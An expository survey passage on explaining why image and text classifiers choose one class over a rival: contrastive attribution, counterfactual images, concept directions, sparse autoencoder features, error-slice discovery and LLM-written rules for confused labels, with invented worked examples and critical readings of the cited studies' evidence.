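A contrastive explanation gives the reasons a network chose one class over a specific rival. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a husky in the snow as a wolf. The fur, muzzle and pointed ears help explain why it didn't choose cat or car, but a husky has them too, so they don't explain why it chose wolf over husky.

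The margin of wolf over husky makes this precise. Writing out its dot product, (w_wolf − w_husky)·h, gives a sum over the entries of the embedding:

Σ (w_wolf,i − w_husky,i) × h_i + (b_wolf − b_husky)

Each term in the sum is one entry's contribution. If an entry has the same weight for both classes, it contributes nothing to the margin, however much it adds to each score.

In an invented example, the first entry measures a dog-like shape and the second measures snow. Let w_husky = (1, 0), w_wolf = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 0.6), with both biases zero.

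| Feature | Adds to wolf | Adds to husky | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-like shape | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Snow | 0.48 | 0.00 | +0.48 |
| Total | 1.08 | 1.00 | +0.08 |

Wolf wins by 0.08, but without the snow husky would win by 0.40. Shape favours husky, yet it also supplies 0.60 of the 1.08 wolf score, so someone who explained only that score would call shape the most important feature.

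Explaining one class's score alone can mislead even more than this. If we add 5 to both classes' weights for shape, wolf scores 6.08 and husky 6.00. The margin is still 0.08, but shape now makes up 92% of the wolf score.

Here, "without the snow" means that the second entry is zero. If that entry is 0.3 for an ordinary photograph, replacing the snow with an ordinary background would give husky a lead of only 0.16. The split also covers only two classes, so an edit that removes wolf's lead over husky might give a third class, such as coyote, the highest score.

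Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and few of them correspond to anything a person could name. The methods below therefore divide the margin among units such as words, parts of a picture, named concepts, or features a second network has learned.

### Contrastive attribution

One way to divide the margin among pixels or words is to multiply each input by the margin's gradient, which measures how quickly the margin changes when that input changes slightly. For the embedding in the example, the gradient is w_wolf − w_husky and the contributions are exactly −0.40 and +0.48. For pixels or words, the contributions are only approximate because the layers between the input and the embedding are not linear.

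In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) examined why a language model predicts one next word instead of another. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution gives the most weight to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is this particular verb. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the most important word was "dog". When they compared "barking" with "walking", the most important word was "stop".

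They also used a method that erases one input word at a time. The contribution of a word is

(drop in the chosen word's score) − (drop in the rival's score)

which is how much the margin shrinks when the word disappears. Suppose "barking" scores 6 and "crying" 5 with the full sentence, and 3 and 4.5 without "dog". Erasing "dog" costs "barking" 3 points and "crying" half a point, so its contribution is 2.5. This measures a real change in the output, but the model has to run again for every word.

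Yin and Neubig checked the explanations on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive methods ranked these deciding words higher overall than ordinary attribution did, and the advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was farther from the predicted word. Ordinary attribution didn't always beat random scores. This is evidence that contrastive explanations find the words that determine the answer grammatically, but GPT-2 could sometimes use other words to reach the same answer.

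Yin and Neubig then tested whether the explanations help people predict the model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw sentences with two easily confused words and guessed which one GPT-2 had rated more likely. GPT-2 was right in exactly half of the cases.

| Explanation shown | All sentences | Sentences where GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 49.75% |
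| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 52.25% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 47.25% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 52.25% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better, after allowing for differences between students and between word pairs. But the gains are only about 1.5 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 2.4 points if the 800 answers per row are treated as independent. In the last column, which matters most for confusions, the students did little better than chance.

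When GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, the explanations often suggested that the cause was a name or pronoun of the other gender earlier in the text, or a name that doesn't indicate gender.

Yin and Neubig also grouped rival words by the evidence the model used to separate them from a chosen word. For "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". The nearest neighbours of "she" in the embedding space were pronouns of various genders, so closeness in that space did not show which words the model separates by the same evidence.

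### Swapping parts of two pictures

One can also look for a change to the picture that reverses the margin, which produces a counterfactual image. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) build this image from two real photographs, one of a bird that the network labels a crested auklet and one of a bird that it labels a red-faced cormorant. Attribution for "auklet" alone might highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak, but the two birds share many of these features.

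The bird network, VGG-16, turns each photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, with 512 numbers per cell, before it chooses a label. The method replaces one cell of the auklet with one cell of the cormorant and runs the rest of the network. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps and keeps the one that makes "cormorant" most probable. It then repeats the search with the remaining cells until cormorant scores higher than auklet. Here the best swap was at the beak. Choosing the best swap at each step is much faster than trying all combinations, but it may use more swaps than necessary.

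On photographs of 200 bird species, the label changed after an average of 7.4 swaps if the other species was chosen at random, and 5.3 if it was a similar one. The other species also affected where the first swap took place. The method picked the same cell of the original picture 78% of the time when it used a different photograph of the same other species, but only 42% of the time when it used a different species. An explanation of why the network chose "auklet" therefore depends a lot on which species it is compared with.

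Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to mistakes. In one, the network had labelled a red-winged blackbird, whose red wing spot was hard to see, as a bronzed cowbird. The best swap copied a red spot from another blackbird. This suggests that the network missed the spot, although showing that adding a feature would help doesn't show that its absence caused the mistake. Other results made less sense, such as one in which the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

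Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore allow swaps only between matching parts, such as a head for a head, and search several photographs of the other class. They report that their explanations are 27% more consistent in matching parts than those of a competing method, and that they find them about ten times as fast. But if the network does respond to legs where a head should be, this rule makes that harder to discover.

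To test whether counterfactuals help people learn, Goyal and colleagues taught 26 machine-learning students to tell pairs of species apart. Students who saw the swapped regions after each mistake later scored 78.77%. Those who saw a heatmap for one class scored 74.29%, and those who learned only that they were wrong scored 71.09%. The advantage was significant only at the 87% confidence level over no explanation and at the 51% level over the heatmap, so it may well be due to chance. An explanation can also help people learn without correctly describing how the network works.

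### Drawing the change

Newer methods generate the change instead of copying it from another photograph. They add noise to the original photograph, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network that creates pictures by removing noise step by step. At each step, they also change the picture slightly to raise the score of the chosen class. According to *FiRe* (2026), a method called DiME introduced this approach but needed a lot of computing.

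An ordinary classifier has not learned to label noisy pictures, so its gradient may be unreliable at the early steps. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) deals with this by estimating the clean picture at each step and giving that to the classifier. When the method changed a photograph towards "tiger cat", a label for a kind of domestic cat, it drew features of a tiger. This led to the discovery that the training images for that class included tigers, although ImageNet has a separate class for them. A person could confirm these wrong labels by looking at the images.

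*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) adapted the method to add a suspected cue to other photographs. For the class "freight car", the adapted method drew graffiti but no part of a freight car. Adding spurious features this way changed the network's predictions, which is stronger evidence of their influence than finding, for example, graffiti in many photographs of freight cars.

An edited picture that changes the classifier's label shows only one of many edits that could change it. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" if the method either darkens the hair or adds a beard. Someone who saw only the picture with darker hair would conclude that the classifier works as it should.

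The diffusion model can also influence the answer, because it generates images that resemble its own training data. If that data included few huskies without snow, the model might leave the snow in place and change the ears. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that methods which depend on outside image generators neglect the classifier's own embedding space. They instead reflect the embedding across the boundary between the two classes and train a network to turn the result into a picture.

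For the husky, the reflection moves the embedding from (1, 0.6) to (1.08, 0.44), where husky wins by 0.08. The new embedding has less snow and a more dog-like shape because changing both is the shortest way across the boundary. Removing all the snow also corrects the decision but changes the embedding more. The reflection is better for showing how close the decision was, and removing the snow is better for showing whether the network would have been right without it.

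*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model and lets users switch named concepts on and off, which makes the change easier to describe. But the explanation applies to the built-in classifier, so it may not show why an existing network made a mistake.

### Concept directions

The entries of an embedding rarely have names, but examples can be used to name a direction in the embedding space. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) started with 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow and blur. For each concept, they collected 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of the two sets. The concept direction, c, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They kept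 the 168 concepts whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on images held back from training.

Adding an amount a of a concept to an embedding changes the margin of class A over class B by

a × ((w_A − w_B)·c)

This is the same split as before, with a concept in place of an entry. To explain a mislabelled image, Abid and colleagues look for the amounts a_i that make the following sum as small as possible:

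CE(h + Σ a_i·c_i, true class) + α·Σ |a_i| + β·|a|

The cross-entropy, CE, favours changes that lead to the right label. The α term pushes most of the amounts to zero, so the explanation contains only a few concepts, and the β term discourages large changes. The method can't add a concept that the image already shows, remove one that it lacks, or add more of a concept than the example images contain. When the network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog, the explanation was too few stripes and too much of other concepts, such as polka dots.

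To test the method on mistakes with a known cause, Abid and colleagues planted spurious cues in the training data of 20 models. Each model learned to recognise five kinds of animal, one of which always appeared with the same cue in training. For example, all the dogs in one training set were in snow, so the model often misclassified dogs without snow. They then checked whether the planted cue was among the three highest-scoring concepts for a misclassified image.

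| Method | Planted cue among the top three |
|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% |
| The same, testing one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on a model without the planted cue | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |

The 4% is especially useful because it means the method names snow when the model has learned to rely on it, rather than for every picture of a dog without snow. This is better evidence than most explanations have. But the cues were easier to find than many real ones, because in the main test each cue was in every training image of its class and on the list of concepts. When Abid and colleagues took the cue off the list, the method named related concepts or ones that often occur with it. A reader who didn't know the right answer could easily mistake one of those for the reason.

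They also examined a model that recognises 114 skin conditions. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones but only 24 of dark ones. Among 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin, 23 had "dark skin type" among the three concepts with the most negative scores. This fits the shortage of training images. Retraining with more images of dark skin would show whether the shortage caused the mistakes.

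A concept direction can be inaccurate if its examples are poorly chosen. Suppose the images chosen for "snow" mostly show dogs, while those without snow mostly show furniture. The classifier may then learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes shape and snow, instead of (0, 1). Moving one unit along this direction raises wolf's lead over husky by 0.40 instead of 0.80, so the method would underestimate the effect of snow by half.

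### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who doesn't think of snow can't put it on the list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder finds features without such a list. It is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ z_j·d_j + constant

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, and z_j is its activation, which is zero for most features and never negative. Training reduces the difference between h and the sum, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them near zero. If only a linear layer follows, feature j contributes

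z_j × ((w_B − w_A)·d_j)

to the margin of B over A. The constant, the biases and whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce account for the rest.

Some of these features are shared by whole groups of classes. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. In one late layer, they found 90 features that were each active for all the ImageNet classes in a larger WordNet group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. A whale feature can help separate whales from warships. But a classifier would probably give it similar weights for two kinds of whale, so it would have little effect on the difference between their scores.

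### Eight features of aircraft

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether such features affect a network's decisions. The network, a ConvNeXt, recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature layer before the output represents each picture as a 7 × 7 grid of patches, with 768 numbers for each patch. Sharma trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 8,192 features on these patches and chose eight features that seemed to match recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings.

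For each feature, Sharma took the 50 test patches where it was most active and tried both blurring that part of the picture and, with the picture unchanged, setting the feature to zero inside the network. The controls were a random patch or a random feature. The margin here is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival.

| Change | Drop in margin | Drop for the random comparison | Labels changed | Labels changed in the comparison |
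|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.623 | 0.110 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.909 | 1.106 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero in the patch | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

Sharma could therefore use the features to find parts of the picture that matter, but the features themselves had almost no effect. The most striking case was a feature for flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wing. Blurring the area around it changed 54% of the labels, but setting the feature to zero everywhere left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places.

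Sharma's explanation is that the network spreads its evidence over many features, so removing one has little effect. This is plausible, since blurring a 3 × 3 area removes all the evidence in it, whichever features represent it. Removing related features together would be a better test. The comparisons are also fairly easy to beat. A random patch may show only sky or runway, and setting a random feature to zero usually changes nothing because most features are inactive in any given picture. Blurring a different part of the same aircraft would be a harder comparison.

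The experiment shows that a feature can be most active exactly where the decisive evidence is and still contribute very little to the margin. This is a warning for anyone trying to find which feature makes the network mistake one particular aircraft for another, although this experiment didn't test that either.

### Finding features that go with a mistake

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the confusion matrix instead. Their tool, SAEfarer, examines a network that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Its dictionary has 6,144 features, of which eight can be active for each word or part of a word. The user selects a cell, such as Sci/Tech articles labelled Business, and the tool ranks the features by

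articles in the cell that activate the feature / all articles that activate the feature

If a feature is active in 200 articles and 30 of them are in this cell, its share is 15%. If only 2% of all articles are in the cell, the feature is clearly associated with the mistake. A high share is weaker evidence when the feature is rare, because two mistakes among three articles could easily be a coincidence.

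Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the ranking shows correlation, not causation. A feature for company names might be common in the mislabelled articles because they are about companies, without affecting the label. Setting the feature to zero would test this, although the aircraft experiment suggests that a single feature may have little effect even when the underlying evidence matters.

Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model with the tool. They found the ranking helpful. Some found features with many errors where the network's mistake seemed reasonable, but they couldn't tell whether the network or the original label was wrong because the tool showed only a few words around each activation. The study recorded the students' opinions of the tool but didn't check whether their explanations for the errors were right.

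### Do confused classes share concepts?

In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks that confuse classes more also have less distinct concepts. They used MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs that can each have several labels, and two methods that extract concepts from a network. CRAFT breaks the network's activations into recurring parts and estimates how important each is. CRP traces a prediction back through the hidden layers and locates the relevant concepts in the picture.

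The distinctiveness of two concepts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is low when they point in similar directions. For the label "person", Amjad and colleagues compared a good and a poor version of each of two networks, using CRAFT:

| Network | Distinctiveness | Confusion score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, good version | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, poor version | 0.48 | 0.26 |
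| VGG-16, good version | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor version | 0.43 | 0.28 |

In both networks, the version with less distinct concepts also had more confusion. But these are only four measurements for one label, and the two versions of each network differ in much more than their concepts. The good ResNet-50 was 82.85% accurate and the poor one 58.24%. Whatever made the poor version worse may have affected both its concepts and its confusion, so the table doesn't show that more distinct concepts would reduce the confusion.

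Amjad and colleagues also report a higher concept error in the poor versions, meaning more of the concepts were irrelevant to the label. They decided themselves which concepts belonged to a person and which to the surroundings, and they recommend a proper study with human judges. About 91% of the pictures with a backpack also contain a person, so it is unclear whether a person in the explanation for "backpack" is a spurious cue or just part of almost every example.

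The method can still suggest which features to test. A network reached 95.92% accuracy on a collection of railway pictures, but its concepts for "person" relied heavily on platforms and staircases. One could test this reliance by showing the network pictures of people on open track.

### Mixed meanings and different dictionaries

Many features learned by autoencoders mix several meanings. Sharma's landing-gear feature was sometimes active on engines. One feature that Kerrigan and colleagues examined seemed to stand for the Space Shuttle when it was most active, but at lower activations it also responded to "shuttled" in an unrelated article and to the USS Enterprise. If this feature contributes to a mistake, calling it "Space Shuttle" may give the wrong reason for the mistake. The examples used to name a feature should therefore include weak activations, and especially the articles the network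 got wrong, even if a language model writes the name.

A different dictionary can also give a different account of the same mistake. Take the husky again, with h = (1, 0.6), and suppose one autoencoder has learned "dog-like shape" and "snow", while another has learned "dog-like shape" and "dog in snow", with the direction (1, 1). Both can reproduce the embedding exactly:

| Dictionary | Sum that gives h | Contributions to wolf's lead |
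|---|---|---|
| Shape, snow | 1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) | −0.40 and +0.48 |
| Shape, dog in snow | 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 1) | −0.16 and +0.24 |

The total is 0.08 both times, but setting "snow" to zero makes husky win by 0.40, while setting "dog in snow" to zero makes it win by only 0.16. The sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily favour the simpler concepts either. If we scale all directions to length 1, the activations add up to 1.6 with "snow" and about 1.25 with "dog in snow", so the penalty for this photograph would be lower with the mixed feature.

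It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Sharma analysed only one autoencoder, on one layer, and Olson and colleagues mention that features may be redundant or artefacts of the sparsity penalty. There is more direct evidence for concepts learned from labelled examples. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Ramaswamy and others in which even slightly different example images changed the explanation.

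The result of editing the photograph doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. If someone replaces the snow with grass and the new embedding is (1, 0), husky wins by 0.40 whichever features an autoencoder has learned. An explanation based on "dog in snow" is still useful if it leads someone to try that edit.

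## Can the reason be found and put into words automatically?

If a network labels 20 photographs of oaks as maples, a person can look through them for the reason. But a network with 1,000 classes may make thousands of mistakes, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Most of their methods collect the inputs that the network mislabels, group similar ones, describe each group in words and check the description on other inputs.

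A useful group is a slice, a set of examples that share a property a person can describe and on which the network does worse than on the rest. Twenty mistakes picked at random may have nothing in common except that the network got them wrong.

### Grouping by appearance and error

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group inputs by their embedding z, their true label y and the label ŷ that the network gave them. Their method, also called Domino, is a mixture model. It assumes that every input belongs to one of a fixed number of groups, and that each group has a typical embedding and its own probabilities for y and ŷ. An input belongs to group s with a probability proportional to

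P(s) · P(z | s) · P(y | s)^γ · P(ŷ | s)^γ

where P(s) is the group's share of all inputs. An algorithm alternates between assigning inputs to groups and re-estimating the groups until the fit stops improving.

The number γ sets how much the labels count compared with appearance. Suppose the network labels a photograph of an oak as maple, and the photograph's embedding fits two equally large groups of oaks equally well. The network outputs "maple" for 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. With γ = 1, the probability that the photograph belongs to the first group is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. With γ = 0, it is 50%, and the method is ordinary clustering by appearance. With a very large γ, the groups approach the cells of the confusion matrix.

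The embeddings usually come from a different network than the one under study. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues use CLIP, which embeds pictures and texts in the same space and places a picture close to the texts that describe it. Domino therefore needs only the inputs and outputs of the network it examines.

To measure how often Domino works, the researchers built 1,235 test cases in which they knew the slice. They created each slice by making a kind of input rare in training, tying a class to an unrelated property or giving some inputs wrong labels. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

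CLIP's embeddings gave better groups than the network's own in tests on photographs with networks that the researchers had actually trained. The share of a group's ten best-fitting inputs that belonged to the planted slice was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP. Because CLIP learned from texts, it tends to separate the kinds of picture people have words for. But the network under study may not treat the pictures in such a group alike.

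The gap was much smaller when the slice came from a spurious cue, probably because a network that relies on a cue also represents it. Using each cell of the confusion matrix as a group worked better than the mixture model for these slices. Someone who knows that a network mistakes oaks for maples can therefore start with the oak–maple cell.

### Blind spots planted on purpose

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, a method that takes the network's embeddings of all images of one class and reduces them to two dimensions with scvis, a relative of t-SNE. It adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate and clusters the points. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster of 20 oaks with 10 errors scores 0.5 × 10 = 5,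 and a cluster of three oaks, all misclassified, scores 1 × 3 = 3.

For a controlled test, Plumb and colleagues trained 100 networks to recognise whether a simple drawing contains a square. They mislabelled certain training pictures, such as those with both a square and a circle, so that each network had one to three known blind spots. They counted a blind spot as found if a method's groups of pictures covered at least 80% of it, including only groups that lay at least 80% inside it. In a second test, they used photographs from MS-COCO and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

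| Method | Blind spots found, drawings | Groups outside any blind spot, drawings | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method found fewer than half of the blind spots in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. Nobody can count the false groups in photographs, because the networks may have blind spots that the researchers didn't plant. All the methods did worse when a network had several blind spots, and many failures came from merging two of them into one group, which no single description fits. It is unclear whether blind spots made with wrong labels resemble those that arise by themselves.

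Choosing a group of photographs because the network mislabels them can make a problem look worse than it is. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the mislabelled 10%, the network seems to fail on all such photographs. One therefore has to test the network on new photographs of zebras with people. A later section covers a user study that applied this check to groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

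### From a group to a phrase

To describe a group in words, Domino averages the group's CLIP embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common class. It then compares the difference with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and picks the phrase with the highest dot product.

In an invented example with two dimensions, the average for all oaks is (1, 0.2) and the average for the group is (1, 0.8). The phrase "oak" has the embedding (1, 0) and "red leaves" has (0, 1). Compared with the group average alone, "oak" scores 1 and "red leaves" scores 0.8, so the chosen phrase would be "oak", which is true of the group but doesn't distinguish it from other oaks. Subtracting the average for all oaks from the group average gives (0, 0.6), and "red leaves" then scores 0.6 and "oak" scores 0.

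In the tests on photographs, Domino ranked the name of the planted slice or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and ranked the name in the top ten in 49% to 57%. Domino can't return a phrase that isn't on the list.

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the phrases. Its method, VisDiff, compares two sets of images, such as oaks labelled maple and oaks labelled correctly. It draws 20 images from each set, captions them with BLIP-2, and uses GPT-4 to propose differences based on the captions. After several rounds with different images, it uses CLIP to measure how well each proposed difference fits every image in both sets.

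VisDiff ranks each proposed description by the probability that a random image from the first set fits it better than a random image from the second. Suppose "red leaves" scores 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22 for three oaks labelled maple, and 0.27, 0.20 and 0.18 for three labelled correctly. The image from the first set scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the probability is 0.89. If red leaves were equally common among the correctly labelled oaks, the probability would be about 0.5.

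Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 150 pairs of image sets with known differences. Its first proposal scored 88% on easy pairs, 75% on medium ones and 61% on hard ones, such as people practising yoga versus meditating in the same kind of landscape. Swapping about 30% of the images between the two sets in the hard pairs lowered the score from 63% to 49%. Groups of real errors are probably at least this mixed. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaces VisDiff's captions with more detailed descriptions of each set and reports higher scores in every comparison except one, where both methods reached 99%.

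GPT-4 wrote the sentences that the researchers used to search for the benchmark's images, proposed the differences and graded the proposals. Its grades correlated at 0.80 with those of four people, so the grading is probably sound. But because GPT-4 also wrote the search sentences, the benchmark may contain few differences that it would fail to propose.

Dunlap and colleagues also used VisDiff to compare ImageNet photographs that two ResNets had both mislabelled with photographs they had labelled correctly. One of its top two descriptions of the mislabelled photographs was "people interacting with objects". To check this, the researchers used a separate network to detect people in the photographs. ResNet-50 was 67.24% accurate on photographs with people and 69.96% on those without, while ResNet-101 was 68.75% and 72.30% accurate, respectively.

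The description passed the check, but it explains very little. If half of the photographs show people, those photographs account for 52% of ResNet-50's errors, barely more than their share. The people may not cause the extra errors either. A photograph of someone using an object often shows several things with their own ImageNet classes, and Tsipras and colleagues found that many apparent mistakes on such photographs are valid labels.

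### Starting from the decision

If two networks mislabel the same 20 oaks, one because of the leaves and the other because of the background, VisDiff gives the same description for both. It sees only the photographs. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, try to avoid this problem by starting inside the network. Their method, TEXTER, explains a single prediction in four steps:

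1. It rewrites the embedding with a sparse autoencoder and estimates how much each feature contributes to the score of a class. It keeps the six features that contribute most.
2. It generates a picture, called a concept image, that activates these six features as strongly as possible.
3. It passes the concept image through the network and translates the resulting embedding into CLIP's embedding space with a linear map, which the researchers trained on a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs.
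4. It returns the closest phrases from a list of about 130 per class, written by two language models.

In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a water snake as a stick insect. TEXTER's phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", and Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the network mistook twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. That is plausible, but the phrases would fit any stick insect and don't mention twigs. Removing the twigs from the photograph would test the idea. TEXTER also explains the score of only one class at a time, so it can highlight features that both classes share, such as the husky's dog-like shape.

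The main evaluation compared the phrases with concept images that TEXTER itself had generated. TEXTER did better on this test than an earlier method that matches phrases to the whole photograph, but the earlier method did better when the researchers compared the phrases with the original photographs.

A third evaluation is more informative. The researchers used another network to locate the part of the photograph that each phrase refers to. They then uncovered that part step by step on a blank picture and measured the score of the predicted class as they did so. The average score was 0.01 to 0.04 higher, depending on the network, with TEXTER's phrases than with phrases picked at random from the same list. TEXTER's phrases thus seem to point to slightly more important regions. This evaluation can't distinguish between two phrases about the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".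 Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that their main scores don't measure whether a phrase names the evidence that the network used.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) looks for groups of errors among the concepts of a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then derives the label from them. Its descriptions of the errors are therefore based on quantities the network uses to choose the label, but the method works only for networks built this way.

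### Rules for confused text labels

A language model can read mislabelled texts directly. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) use one to write rules for telling confused labels apart. Their classifier is also a language model, Qwen3-32B. One of their data sets has product listings from the online shop Flipkart, under 351 labels. For each listing, an embedding model retrieves the ten most similar labels, and Qwen3-32B chooses among them.

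Gupta and colleagues first run this classifier on the training texts and count how often it takes label A for label B, separately for each direction. They keep the most frequent pairs, as many as they need to cover 75% of the errors. A language model then writes the rules in three stages:

1. **Diagnosis.** For each text of class A that the classifier labelled B, the model learns which label is correct. It writes two or three sentences on what points to A, why B was tempting and which cue would help with other texts.
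2. **Consolidation.** The model reads all the diagnoses for "A taken for B", keeps the signals that recur and writes a rule for choosing A over B.
3. **Merging.** If the classifier also takes B for A, the model combines the two rules into one.

The 3,564 training errors on Flipkart led to 455 rules. According to one, "Bar Glasses" and "Glasses & Tumblers" are confused because the word "tumbler" occurs in both. The rule assigns listings that mention cocktails or double-walled steel to "Bar Glasses" and those that mention everyday table use to "Glasses & Tumblers".

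To classify a new text, the method adds a confusion partner for each of the ten candidates, the label that the classifier most often confuses with that candidate in either direction. It also puts the rules for all pairs among the candidates into the prompt. The table reports macro F1. A label's F1 combines the share of its texts that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's answers for that label that are correct. Macro F1 averages this over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

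| Version | Products (351 labels) | Scientific texts (134 labels) | Legal texts (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels in the prompt | 65.5 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Ten candidates | 66.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Ten candidates and partners | 74.2 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| Ten candidates and rules | 68.8 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| Ten candidates, partners and rules | 76.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| RoBERTa trained on the labelled texts | 81.7 | 80.4 | 78.1 |

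On products, the full method scored 10 points higher than the ten candidates alone, and 7.5 of those points came from the partners. The partners helped because the original ten candidates lacked the correct label for 14% of the listings, a problem unrelated to the classifier's reasons. The rules added the other 2.5 points. When the correct label was available, they lowered the share of wrong choices from 21.9% to 17.1%. On scientific texts, nearly all of the gain came from the rules, but the full method was not significantly better than putting all the labels in the prompt.

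The classifier mistook "Western Wear" for "Fusion Wear" 112 times with retrieval alone and 71 times with partners and rules. Comparing two labels in each rule also mattered. When Gupta and colleagues rewrote the rules as separate descriptions of each label, the score on products was 74.8, barely above the 74.2 without any rules.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model, did better on all three data sets after training on the same labelled texts. On scientific and legal texts it led by about 20 points, so the examples contain far more information than the rules about how the labels differ. The rules are more useful when examples are scarce. With a tenth of the training data, RoBERTa scored 31.8 on products and the full method scored 70.2.

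### A useful rule can give the wrong reason

The higher scores show that the rules help the classifier, but a rule can help even if its explanation of the original mistake is wrong. The model that writes a diagnosis is given the text and the correct answer, but it has no access to the computation that produced the wrong label, even when it is the same model as the classifier. One could test whether "tumbler" caused the confusion by deleting the word from the listings and checking whether the labels change.

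In another experiment by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-235B, a larger model, wrote rules based on its own confusions. The researchers gave these rules and the matching partners, unchanged, to four other models, and the scores on products rose by roughly 7 to 10 points. One of the four did better with them than with rules for its own confusions. The rules therefore seem to describe how the shop uses its labels more than the peculiarities of one model. Many of the mistakes may well occur because the models lack information about the shop's conventions, but that is a different claim from the one about "tumbler".

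The three researchers also read 50 of the rules and accepted 87.3% of them on average. They were judging their own method, and they checked whether each rule separates the two labels correctly, which doesn't show why the model confused them. There may be nothing to explain when two labels mean the same thing. Of the 737 mistakes that remained on products, 114 were between "Car Interior & Exterior" and "Car Interior", which are equivalent labels in different branches of the catalogue.

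### Letting the model test its own hypothesis

Some newer methods also test the reasons they propose. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to suggest why networks that locate objects in pictures make errors, then checks whether errors become steadily more likely as the suspected property becomes stronger. If a network mislabels 10% of oaks with a few red leaves, 30% of half-red ones and 60% of fully red ones, the pattern supports leaf colour as the reason. This is still only a correlation. The reddest oaks may also be the ones people plant in gardens, so the garden background could be causing the errors.

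*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program built on language models that proposes a property a network may rely on, runs experiments on the network and starts again if the results don't fit. Unlike VisDiff's descriptions, its hypotheses have to predict how a particular network behaves. The researchers tested the program on 130 models with planted dependencies, where they knew the right answer, and its conclusions improved when it reviewed them.

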